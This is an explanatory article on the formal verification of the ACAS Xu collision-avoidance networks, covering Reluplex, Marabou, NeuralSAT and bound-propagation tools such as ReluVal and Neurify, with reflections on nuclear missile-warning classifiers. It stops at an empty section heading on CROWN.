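# What the formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks shows about nuclear warning classifiers

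## The ACAS Xu networks and the question they raise for missile warning

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose an advisory, such as a left turn at 1.5 degrees per second. The official version looks up its advisories in a very large table. In 2016 a group of engineers trained a neural network to imitate that table using a fraction of the memory. The 45 small networks that grew out of this experiment became the standard test case for the formal verification of neural networks. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. Such a guarantee would be very valuable in a system that warns of nuclear attack, if that system came to rely on a neural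 network. Whether the success with ACAS Xu suggests that this guarantee is achievable depends on what made the proofs possible for the aircraft networks.

### The table and its neural copy

Large airliners already carry an older system, TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The ACAS X family is intended to succeed it and includes ACAS Xa for manned aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones. Its designers derived the avoidance rules from a model of encounters instead of writing them by hand. The model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to further situations with certain probabilities, and both collisions and needless alerts incur penalties. Dynamic programming works backwards through the possible situations to calculate the expected total penalty for every advisory in every situation. ACAS Xu stores these values as scores and picks the advisory with the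 lowest score.

For horizontal manoeuvres, ACAS Xu chooses between five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The raw output of the dynamic programming was too large for aircraft computers. It took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016). Thinning out the grid of situations shrank it by a factor of 180, which still left 120 million situations with five scores each. That is 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes a number. Certified aircraft computers are old and have much less memory than a laptop, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer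 and Owen, 2018) put the practical target at under 120 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues first tried ordinary compression, folding the table along its symmetries and merging parts that were nearly alike, but it did not work well enough. The most faithful version still took up 813 megabytes. The smallest took up 173, but its best advisory differed from the original table's in almost 12% of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers took up only 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the original, and its best advisory differed in about 2% of situations.

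Part of that accuracy came from how the engineers trained the network. It had to reproduce the scores as well as the winning advisory, because ACAS Xu allows for imprecise sensors by combining the scores of several likely situations before it picks an advisory. The lowest score wins, but the best two scores are often close together, so a small numerical error can swap them. The engineers therefore penalised an error more heavily if it raised the best advisory's score or lowered another's. With this penalty the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with an ordinary squared-error penalty.

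The single network also took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was a problem because the system may have to handle up to 30 intruding aircraft in the one second between advisories. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 networks, each roughly a fiftieth of the size of the original. Only one of them has to run for any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

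### What goes into the networks and what comes out

Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder).

| Variable | Meaning | Role in the 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder, in feet | input |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | input |
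| v_own | speed of the ownship, in feet per second | input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | input |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds | selects the network |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network |

The last two variables take only a few fixed values. There are five possible previous advisories, and the designers allowed nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network, which takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories.

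Between input and output lie six hidden layers of 50 units each. A unit takes all the values from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products together and adds one more fixed number, the bias. It then applies the function max(0, x), which goes by the name of ReLU (rectified linear unit): a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero. If V is the list of values in one layer, W the grid of weights leading to the next layer and B that layer's biases, the next layer's values are

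max(0, W·V + B),

with the maximum taken separately for each unit. The output layer works the same way without the maximum, since a score may be negative. Training sets the weights and biases; afterwards they stay fixed, and the same five inputs always give the same five scores.

The ReLU lets such a network compute more than straight lines. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), can add the two results to get the absolute value of x. The graph of that function has two straight pieces that meet at a corner at zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units and five inputs, so its scores form a surface with a great many flat pieces joined at creases. The arithmetic on any one piece is simple, but proving anything about the whole network is hard because there are so many pieces.

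The size of each network follows from its shape. The first hidden layer needs 5 × 50 = 250 weights, the five connections between successive hidden layers need 50 × 50 = 2,500 each, and the output layer needs 50 × 5 = 250. That makes 13,000 weights. Every hidden unit and every output also has a bias, which adds 305, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes each this comes to 53 kilobytes, and all 45 networks together take up about 2.4 megabytes. The figure agrees with the "less than 3MB" that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave when they published the first proofs about these networks. (The 2018 paper describes a slightly smaller variant, with 45 units per layer and about 11,000 parameters. The networks that became the test case have 50.)

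### Why simulation was not enough

The neural copies performed well in simulation. Julian and colleagues ran the original single network through more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise, and the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 18% lower than with the table. They attributed this to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points, where the table jumps from one value to the next. The 45-network version went through 10 million encounters. It was less safe than the table at first, but very slightly safer after two rounds of changes to its training.

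None of this rules out a fault, because simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The table rounds every real situation to one of its 120 million entries, and a computer can check them all. Replacing the table with a network saved memory but made it impossible to check every case one by one. The network accepts any distance, angle and speed, and its behaviour at two tested points does not settle its behaviour at a third point between them.

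A rough calculation shows how wide the gaps are. Suppose each of the 1.5 million encounters tests the networks on a hundred different situations, and these 150 million situations are divided evenly among the 45 networks. Each network then gets about 3.3 million test points, enough for a grid with only about 20 values for each of the five inputs (20⁵ is 3.2 million). The distance input runs to about 60,000 feet, so neighbouring test values would be some 3,000 feet apart. Real encounter sets are not evenly spread. The one that Julian and colleagues used concentrates on near misses, which is sensible but leaves other regions even more thinly covered. Ten times as many encounters would raise the number of values per input from 20 to about 32.

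Good averages can also hide where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu lookup tables, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of cases where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of cases where the advisory was a turn, so the disagreement is concentrated in situations where an aircraft needs to manoeuvre. Some of it probably comes from the tables, which seem to be a different edition. They hold nearly 90 million situations for each previous advisory, whereas the 2016 table held 120 million altogether.

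Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. It starts from a property (or specification), which is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For example, one property used by Katz and colleagues says that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing fast. The evenly spaced grid above could have no points in that 300-foot band. A verifier searches for a counterexample, a concrete input in the region for which the network breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific fault to study, as they would if a test had found it. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region, which testing can never establish.

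### A prototype, not the system in service

Katz and colleagues described the 45 networks in 2017 as an "early prototype", and ACAS Xu itself does not run on them. The same phrase appears in the title of a later and much less favourable study, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The networks became well known because verification researchers needed a realistic network small enough to handle.

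The official system developed separately. RTCA (2020), the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, published the 1,935-page ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, in December 2020. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued a matching standard the same month, and *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) sets out the algorithm. The 2020 text still stands. According to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025), the programme office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the resources to update DO-386 and will only document the changes needed. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) nevertheless lists the standard under TSO-C211a, an FAA order on equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reported that the order took effect on 26 February 2026.

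Boniol and colleagues state that the ACAS Xu logic in operation relies on certified lookup tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that recent flight management computers offer 512 megabytes of memory, still well short of what the tables require. They class the open-source neural versions of the logic as proofs of concept.

It is harder to establish which drones in service carry ACAS Xu, if any. Ball (2020), in *Detect and Avoid System Installed on National Guard UAS*, reported an agreement to equip two US Air National Guard MQ-9 drones with a radar, a processor and the older TCAS. But that was nine months before the ACAS Xu standard came out, so it is weak evidence about today's fleet. In any case, the 45 networks are a research prototype, and no regulator has had to decide whether a proof about them would be enough to approve them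 for flight.

### From aircraft to missile warning

A nuclear warning system has minutes to determine from sensor readings whether somebody has launched missiles. A warning classifier would be a learned model that does part of this work. It would take in either raw sensor data or a track, which is an estimate of an object's position, speed and course over time, computed from many readings. It would then label the input as a missile launch, a particular type of missile, or something harmless. A false alarm could feed into a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and a missed attack could leave a government no time to respond. Testing is also a weaker safeguard here than in aviation. Air traffic supplies many examples of aircraft passing one another, but nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, and an attacker may deliberately create conditions that no test included. A proof is attractive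 because it covers every input in a region, including those nobody thought to test.

Three features of the ACAS Xu networks affect whether such a proof is feasible. First, each network takes only five numbers as input, whereas a single image of just 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Second, the networks are small, with 300 ReLUs each, and the work of a proof can grow very steeply as ReLUs are added. Third, their specifications are clear. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation as a range of feet, radians and feet per second and state which advisories are acceptable there. A classifier that works on tracks might keep some of this clarity, since speed and course are also physical quantities. For a classifier that works on raw infrared images, somebody would first have to specify which combinations of pixel values count as a missile.

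## How an SMT solver proved properties of the networks

The first proofs about the 45 networks came from Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex"), which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Earlier tools for verifying neural networks had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers.

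### Turning a property into a search

Reluplex searches for a counterexample by a method that can also establish that there is none.

Take property 3, the one about an intruder closing fast from almost straight ahead. In full, it applies when

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and its heading is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite. To check that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in this region, the user gives Reluplex a description of the network, the limits on the inputs and the negated requirement, which is that the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If some set of values satisfies all of these, its five inputs are a counterexample. If none does, the property holds everywhere in the region.

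Some properties require a particular advisory, such as "strong right" in property 5, to have the lowest score. The negation is that at least one of the other four advisories scores as low or lower, so the solver has four alternatives to rule out.

Most of the network is easy to describe. Each unit's weighted sum is a linear equation, and only the ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore give each hidden unit two variables, one for its sum before the ReLU and one for its value afterwards. Linear equations connect the "after" values of one layer to the "before" values of the next. An ACAS Xu network becomes 610 variables (five inputs, 300 pairs and five outputs) and 305 linear equations, together with 300 constraints of the form

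after = max(0, before).

Without those 300 constraints, standard methods would solve the problem quickly. The obvious way to handle a ReLU is to consider separately the case where it is active (its sum is positive) and the case where it is inactive (its value is zero). Once every unit has a case, only linear equations remain. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Reluplex was an attempt to avoid most of the combinations in practice.

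### Repairing one violation at a time

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds, then repairs the violations one by one.

Each equation expresses one dependent variable in terms of free variables. The algorithm can change a free variable directly, and the dependent variables change accordingly. If a dependent variable is out of bounds, the algorithm first rearranges its equation to swap it with a free variable, a step called a pivot. It can then move the variable back within its bounds, although this may push another variable out, which then needs repair too. If a dependent variable is out of bounds and no free variable in its equation has room to move in the right direction, the constraints have no solution.

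Reluplex treats a broken ReLU as a violation to repair, like a broken bound. If a unit's "before" value is 0 and its "after" value is 0.5, Reluplex can lower the "after" value to 0 or raise the "before" value to 0.5. Either change may break a bound elsewhere, so Reluplex repairs all the bounds first, then a ReLU, then any bounds broken by that repair.

Such repairs could repeat forever. To prevent this, Reluplex counts its repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem in two when a count reaches five. The ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other, so it is linear in both. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five was a good threshold. The search must end because there are finitely many ReLUs to split. The researchers proved that the procedure is sound (it never declares a false property proved) and complete (it always reaches an answer, given enough time), but the proof assumes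 exact arithmetic and their program used rounded floating-point numbers.

### A two-unit example

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the small network that computes the absolute value of its input x. Call the first unit's values p before the ReLU and p⁺ after it, and the second unit's values q and q⁺. The output is y. The equations are

p = x, q = −x and y = p⁺ + q⁺,

and the ReLUs require p⁺ = max(0, p) and q⁺ = max(0, q). The problem is to find an input between 0 and 1 for which the output is between 0.5 and 1. Anyone can see that 0.5 will do, but the example shows how Reluplex gets there. It starts with every variable at zero.

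| Step | x | p | p⁺ | q | q⁺ | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from p⁺ + q⁺ |
| Raise p⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p⁺ differs from max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q differs from −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

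Only the third violation involves a ReLU. Ordinary simplex steps repair the others. (In simplex, the equations always hold. Each one has an extra variable that holds any discrepancy and is required to be zero, so a mismatch such as "p differs from x" counts as a broken bound.) After five changes, every constraint holds with x = 0.5, and Reluplex did not have to split either ReLU. If this output were forbidden, x = 0.5 would be the counterexample.

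### How bounds and conflicts cut down the cases

The example has a solution, but to prove that a problem has none, Reluplex relies heavily on bounds. In each equation, the bounds on the right-hand variables limit the variable on the left. If v = 2a − 3b, with a between 0 and 1 and b between −1 and 2, then v is at least 2·0 − 3·2 = −6 and at most 2·1 − 3·(−1) = 5. The lowest value comes from the lower bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of those with negative ones. The highest value comes from the opposite bounds. Each new bound may tighten others. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is always positive, the unit is always active, and if the sum is always negative, the unit is always inactive. In either case, Reluplex doesn't need to split on that ReLU.

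The two-unit network can also illustrate this. Suppose the output must be at least 1.5 while the input stays between 0 and 1. Then p is at most 1, so p⁺ is too. q is never above 0, so q⁺ is 0. The output is therefore at most 1, so no solution exists.

Now let the input range from −1 to 1. Both p and q can reach 1, so the bounds allow an output of 2. They miss the fact that p and q cannot both be positive. A split on the first unit settles the matter:

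- If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so q⁺ is 0 and the output is at most 1.
- If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0, so p⁺ is 0 and the output is again at most 1.

The output cannot reach 1.5 in either case, which proves that it stays below 1.5 for every input in the range. The solver needed one split to settle both ReLUs.

In the ACAS Xu networks, too, Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest. Fixing one unit narrows its range of values, which narrows the ranges of the sums in every later layer, and some of those ranges then no longer cross zero. Ten per cent of the 300 ReLUs is 30, which still leaves about a billion combinations of cases, but the solver can abandon many of them early. Tightening also takes time, so the program updated one variable's bounds after each pivot and went through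 all the equations only once every few thousand pivots.

Conflict analysis saves further work by letting the solver undo several splits at once. A conflict occurs when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, which means that the current combination of cases is impossible. The simplest response, undoing the latest split and trying its other case, wastes work if that split played no part in the conflict. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the first five. The contradiction will remain whichever cases it tries for the sixth, seventh and eighth, so it can undo all three and go straight to the other case of the fifth.

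### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple problems, using two of the 45 networks. For each problem, a solver had four hours to find an input that made a certain output at least as large as a given number.

| Solver | Problems solved | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
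| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Z3 | 0 | none |
| CVC4 | 0 | none |

Gurobi is a commercial optimiser for linear problems, including ones with yes-or-no variables. The other four competitors are general-purpose SMT solvers. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi's logs showed that it finished quickly unless it had to split a problem into cases, in which case it ran out of time.

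All eight problems in the comparison had a solution, so it tested how well the solvers find one, but not how well they prove that none exists. Gurobi also received a basic encoding of the ReLUs that used a very large constant, where tighter bounds on each unit would have helped. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to Reluplex with an optional mode that tightens the bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi, because the two approaches can do well on different problems.

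The main experiment covered ten properties. Properties 1 to 4 apply to most or all of the networks, and each of the other six applies to a single network. In the table, COC stands for "clear of conflict", and each time is the total for all the networks in that row.

| Property | What it requires | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC score stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
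| | | ran out of time on 4 | | |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC never has the worst score | proved for 1 network | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| | | violated by 35 | 23 hours | 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not COC | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not COC | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
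| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | ran out of time | | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | violated | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | proved | 28 hours | 227,002 |
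| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | proved | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a mismatch, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table.

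Reluplex avoided much of the search, as the number of splits shows. Property 3 took an average of 1,240 splits per network. The deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks in each row of the results table, ranged from 21 to 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network.

Solving times depended partly on the size of the region. Properties 3 and 4, which confine the intruder to a 300-foot band almost straight ahead, took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 6, which allows distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and a wide range of speeds, took two days on a single network. Reluplex failed to settle Property 7, which covers every direction and heading, every distance up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Many units stay active or inactive throughout a narrow region, so bound tightening settles them at the outset. More units can switch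 in a wide region, which leaves the solver with more splitting to do.

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the division into 45 small networks also made each one easier to verify, although nobody had planned it for that purpose. In early experiments, they found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

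### Robustness around a point and everywhere

The ten properties depend on knowing which advisory is right in a given region. Local robustness, which requires less knowledge, means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. For ACAS Xu, the same advisory must keep the lowest score when each of the five inputs changes by up to δ. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points, with five values of δ.

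| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample | proved | proved |
| 2 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 3 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 4 | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample | proved | proved |
| 5 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |

At points 1 and 4, the largest distance δ at which the network is robust lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Further tests between those values could narrow this range to any desired precision. Proof time rose quickly with distance. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

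A counterexample to local robustness can be correct behavior, because the right advisory has to change somewhere, and near that boundary a small change in the inputs should change the advisory. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tested a different requirement, which lets the advisory change but requires every score to change by less than ε when the inputs change by at most δ. They kept δ at 0.018, tested five points with three values of ε, and proved the property in 12 of the 15 cases.

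Point 1 was the hardest of these. Reluplex took 5 seconds to find a counterexample for ε = 0.01 and about two hours to find one for ε = 0.02. It took 10.6 hours to prove that the property held for ε = 0.03. Running five machines in parallel, each checking a different part of the negated property, cut this to 2.5 hours.

Even many such tests would leave gaps between the points. Global robustness would close these gaps by requiring every score to differ by less than ε between any two inputs in the region that lie within δ of each other. To check this, the solver needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Because the inputs can lie anywhere in the region, the solver can fix few of the ReLUs as active or inactive at the outset. In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but it could prove global robustness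 only for networks with a few dozen, and the ACAS Xu networks were larger than that.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) grouped inputs with known correct answers into clusters, and kept dividing any cluster with more than one answer until each had only one. Each cluster defined a region where the network should give a single answer. Reluplex then checked, for each wrong answer, whether any input in the region produced it. In the ACAS Xu network and in a network that reads handwritten digits, they found some regions that were completely safe and others that were safe only from particular wrong answers. The method checks whole regions instead of single points, and mostly avoids the boundaries between answers. But it assumes that all the inputs between examples with the same answer should share that answer. The data are evidence for this but cannot guarantee it.

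### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same procedure, but its developers have since replaced much of it. By default, version 2.0, which Wu and colleagues describe, adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on that total. It also computes bounds layer by layer through the whole network each time the search reaches a new combination of cases, whereas Reluplex derived them from individual equations.

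Marabou can also divide a problem among several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and splits ReLUs if it has more. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the default is to split their ranges.

Another addition is a proof certificate, a record that a separate program can check. Without one, when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust that the solver has no bugs. Counterexamples don't need a certificate, because anyone can check them by running the network on the input. Marabou's certificate lists every case the search ended in and gives, for each one, an equation that the bounds make impossible. In the two-unit example with inputs from −1 to 1, the equation for the active case would be y − x = 0, which cannot hold if y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1.

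Marabou produced the first certificates for the ACAS Xu networks, succeeding in 113 of 180 problems. Together, the certificates covered more than 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of these, and another SMT solver confirmed the rest.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex gave up one of the main strengths of SMT solvers. A typical SMT solver has a logical part, which tracks the choices between cases, and an arithmetic part, which checks whether a set of choices is possible. When a combination fails, the logical part can record the reason as a new rule, which is called clause learning. For example, if unit 12 being active and unit 40 being inactive always leads to a contradiction, the solver never has to try that pair again. Reluplex moved the ReLUs into the arithmetic part, which avoided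 many splits but lost most of the benefit of clause learning.

Their own solver, NeuralSAT, puts the choices back into the logical part and uses layer-by-layer bounds for the arithmetic. It also occasionally restarts the search, keeping the clauses it has learned. On one difficult set of problems, clause learning and restarts together let it verify 53% more problems. The developers of Marabou were also working on clause learning in 2024.

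An annual competition compares these solvers with other methods. Marabou came second in 2023 but was not among the 13 entrants in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralSAT came fourth in the main track. There are now 186 ACAS Xu problems, because the organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. NeuralSAT solved 183 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving all 139 properties that hold and missing three of the 47 counterexamples. Across the main track, the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, though none of these were on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and the best performers overall were programs that combine bound propagation with branch and bound.

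## How bound propagation cut the work from hours to seconds

Reluplex used bounds to avoid some of its splits, but it still worked by searching for a counterexample. In 2018 researchers began to publish programs that start from the bounds instead. Such a program uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. If those limits rule out a violation, the property holds. Otherwise, the program repeatedly divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, which is called branch and bound. Programs that combine the two methods now take seconds to settle ACAS Xu properties that took Reluplex hours or days.

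### Intervals

In its simplest form, bound propagation computes an interval for every unit, starting from the permitted range of each input and working through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it combines lower and upper limits as Reluplex did for single equations. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. One pass through an ACAS Xu network uses each of the 13,000 weights about twice, so it takes roughly as much computation as running the network on two inputs, yet the result covers every input in the region. For example, if the upper limit on the "strong left" score is below the lower limit on the "clear of conflict" score, then "clear of conflict" cannot have the lowest score anywhere in the region.

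Unfortunately, the intervals are often too wide. Take again the two-unit network

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. As with Reluplex's bounds, plain intervals allow any output from 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove it.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Interval arithmetic treats values as independent even when they depend on the same inputs. Their program, ReluVal, reduces the problem by keeping a formula for each unit in terms of the network's inputs. If two units compute 2x and −x, with x between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between −1 and 2. ReluVal adds the formulas, gets x, and puts the sum between 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this method removed about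 86% of the overestimation.

ReluVal can carry the formula through a ReLU only if the ReLU is always active or always inactive in the region. If a unit's sum can be either positive or negative, ReluVal replaces the formula with numerical limits. Both sums in the example can be either, so ReluVal's first attempt also gives a range of 0 to 2.

### Cutting up the input region

ReluVal then cuts the input range in half. In the example, cutting at zero separates the same two cases as Reluplex's split on a ReLU, so two more passes prove the property.

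With more inputs, the regions are boxes, and branch and bound works through a list of them. It takes a box, computes bounds, and discards the box if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise, it runs the network on a point in the box, usually the midpoint, to check for a counterexample. If the point isn't one, it cuts the box in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

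The program doesn't have to keep cutting until every ReLU is decided. In the example, the box from −0.01 to 0.01 leaves both units undecided, but plain intervals limit the output there to 0.02, far below 1. Wang and colleagues showed that this holds in general. If the program cuts every input's range into N equal parts, it overestimates the width of the output range by at most

2L·w / N,

where w is the width of the original region and L is a fixed number for each network that limits how fast the output interval can widen as the inputs' ranges widen. Enough cuts can therefore make the error as small as anyone likes.

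Cutting each of the five inputs into N parts makes N⁵ boxes, so it matters which input the program cuts. ReluVal estimates how strongly each input can affect the output, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. This reduced running time by up to 96% compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order. If the output only rises or only falls as one input increases, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range. It also divides the boxes among many processor cores, since no box depends on the result for another.

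Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain varied widely. The time to check property 6 fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds, while the time for property 2 fell only from 34 hours to 33. The total for the ten original properties fell from at least 13 days to about two days, and property 2 accounted for two-thirds of the remaining time.

The boxes also show where a property holds and where it fails. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed the angles and speeds, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and asked whether the network always advised a strong right turn. ReluVal divided the range into about 262,000 pieces, proved that the network did so up to 6,402 feet, and found counterexamples beyond that.

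ReluVal also found more counterexamples than a well-known attack that follows the network's gradients from a starting point towards a wrong answer. On 40 properties that the networks violated, ReluVal found a counterexample for all 40, while the attack found one for 24 when it had 50 starting points and for only 6 when it had ten. When the attack fails, a counterexample may still exist, whereas branch and bound keeps dividing the regions that might contain one.

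### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Cutting takes a lot of computation, so the next improvement was to get tighter bounds from each pass. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes Neurify, the same group's successor to ReluVal. When a ReLU is undecided, Neurify still keeps a formula by replacing the ReLU's bent graph with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

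Let z be the unit's sum, with a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. The ReLU's graph runs flat from z = l to zero and then rises to the value u at z = u. A straight line between those two end points lies on or above the graph all the way:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example, both units have l = −1 and u = 1. The first unit's sum is x, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. The second unit's sum is −x, so its upper line is (1 − x)/2. Added together they give

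(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves in a single pass, without any cut, that the output is never above 1. Each line alone is a rather poor approximation, since it gives 0.5 at x = 0, where both units are 0. But the first line is high where the second is low, and plain intervals lose that relationship.

The lines give tight bounds only if the limits l and u are tight. If a program had estimated that both sums lie between −2 and 2, the lines would be (x + 2)/2 and (2 − x)/2, which add up to 2, no better than plain intervals. Ehlers used the same upper line in 2017 but computed the limits with plain interval propagation, which Wang and colleagues say caused large errors. Neurify instead computes each layer's limits from the linear formulas of the layers before it.

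Neurify's lower line, uz/(u − l), is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. In the example, the two units' lower lines are x/2 and −x/2, which add up to 0, the true minimum. For a single unit, such a line can be worse than an interval. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of these methods, notes that the band between Neurify's lines does not always lie inside ReluVal's interval. At x = −1, for example, the first unit's lower line is at −0.5, although a ReLU is never negative. The lines help when later layers combine many units. Wang and colleagues found that the lines removed on average about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's method did, and reported average speed-ups of 5,000 times over Reluplex and 20 times over ReluVal.

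### CROWN and the choice of slopes

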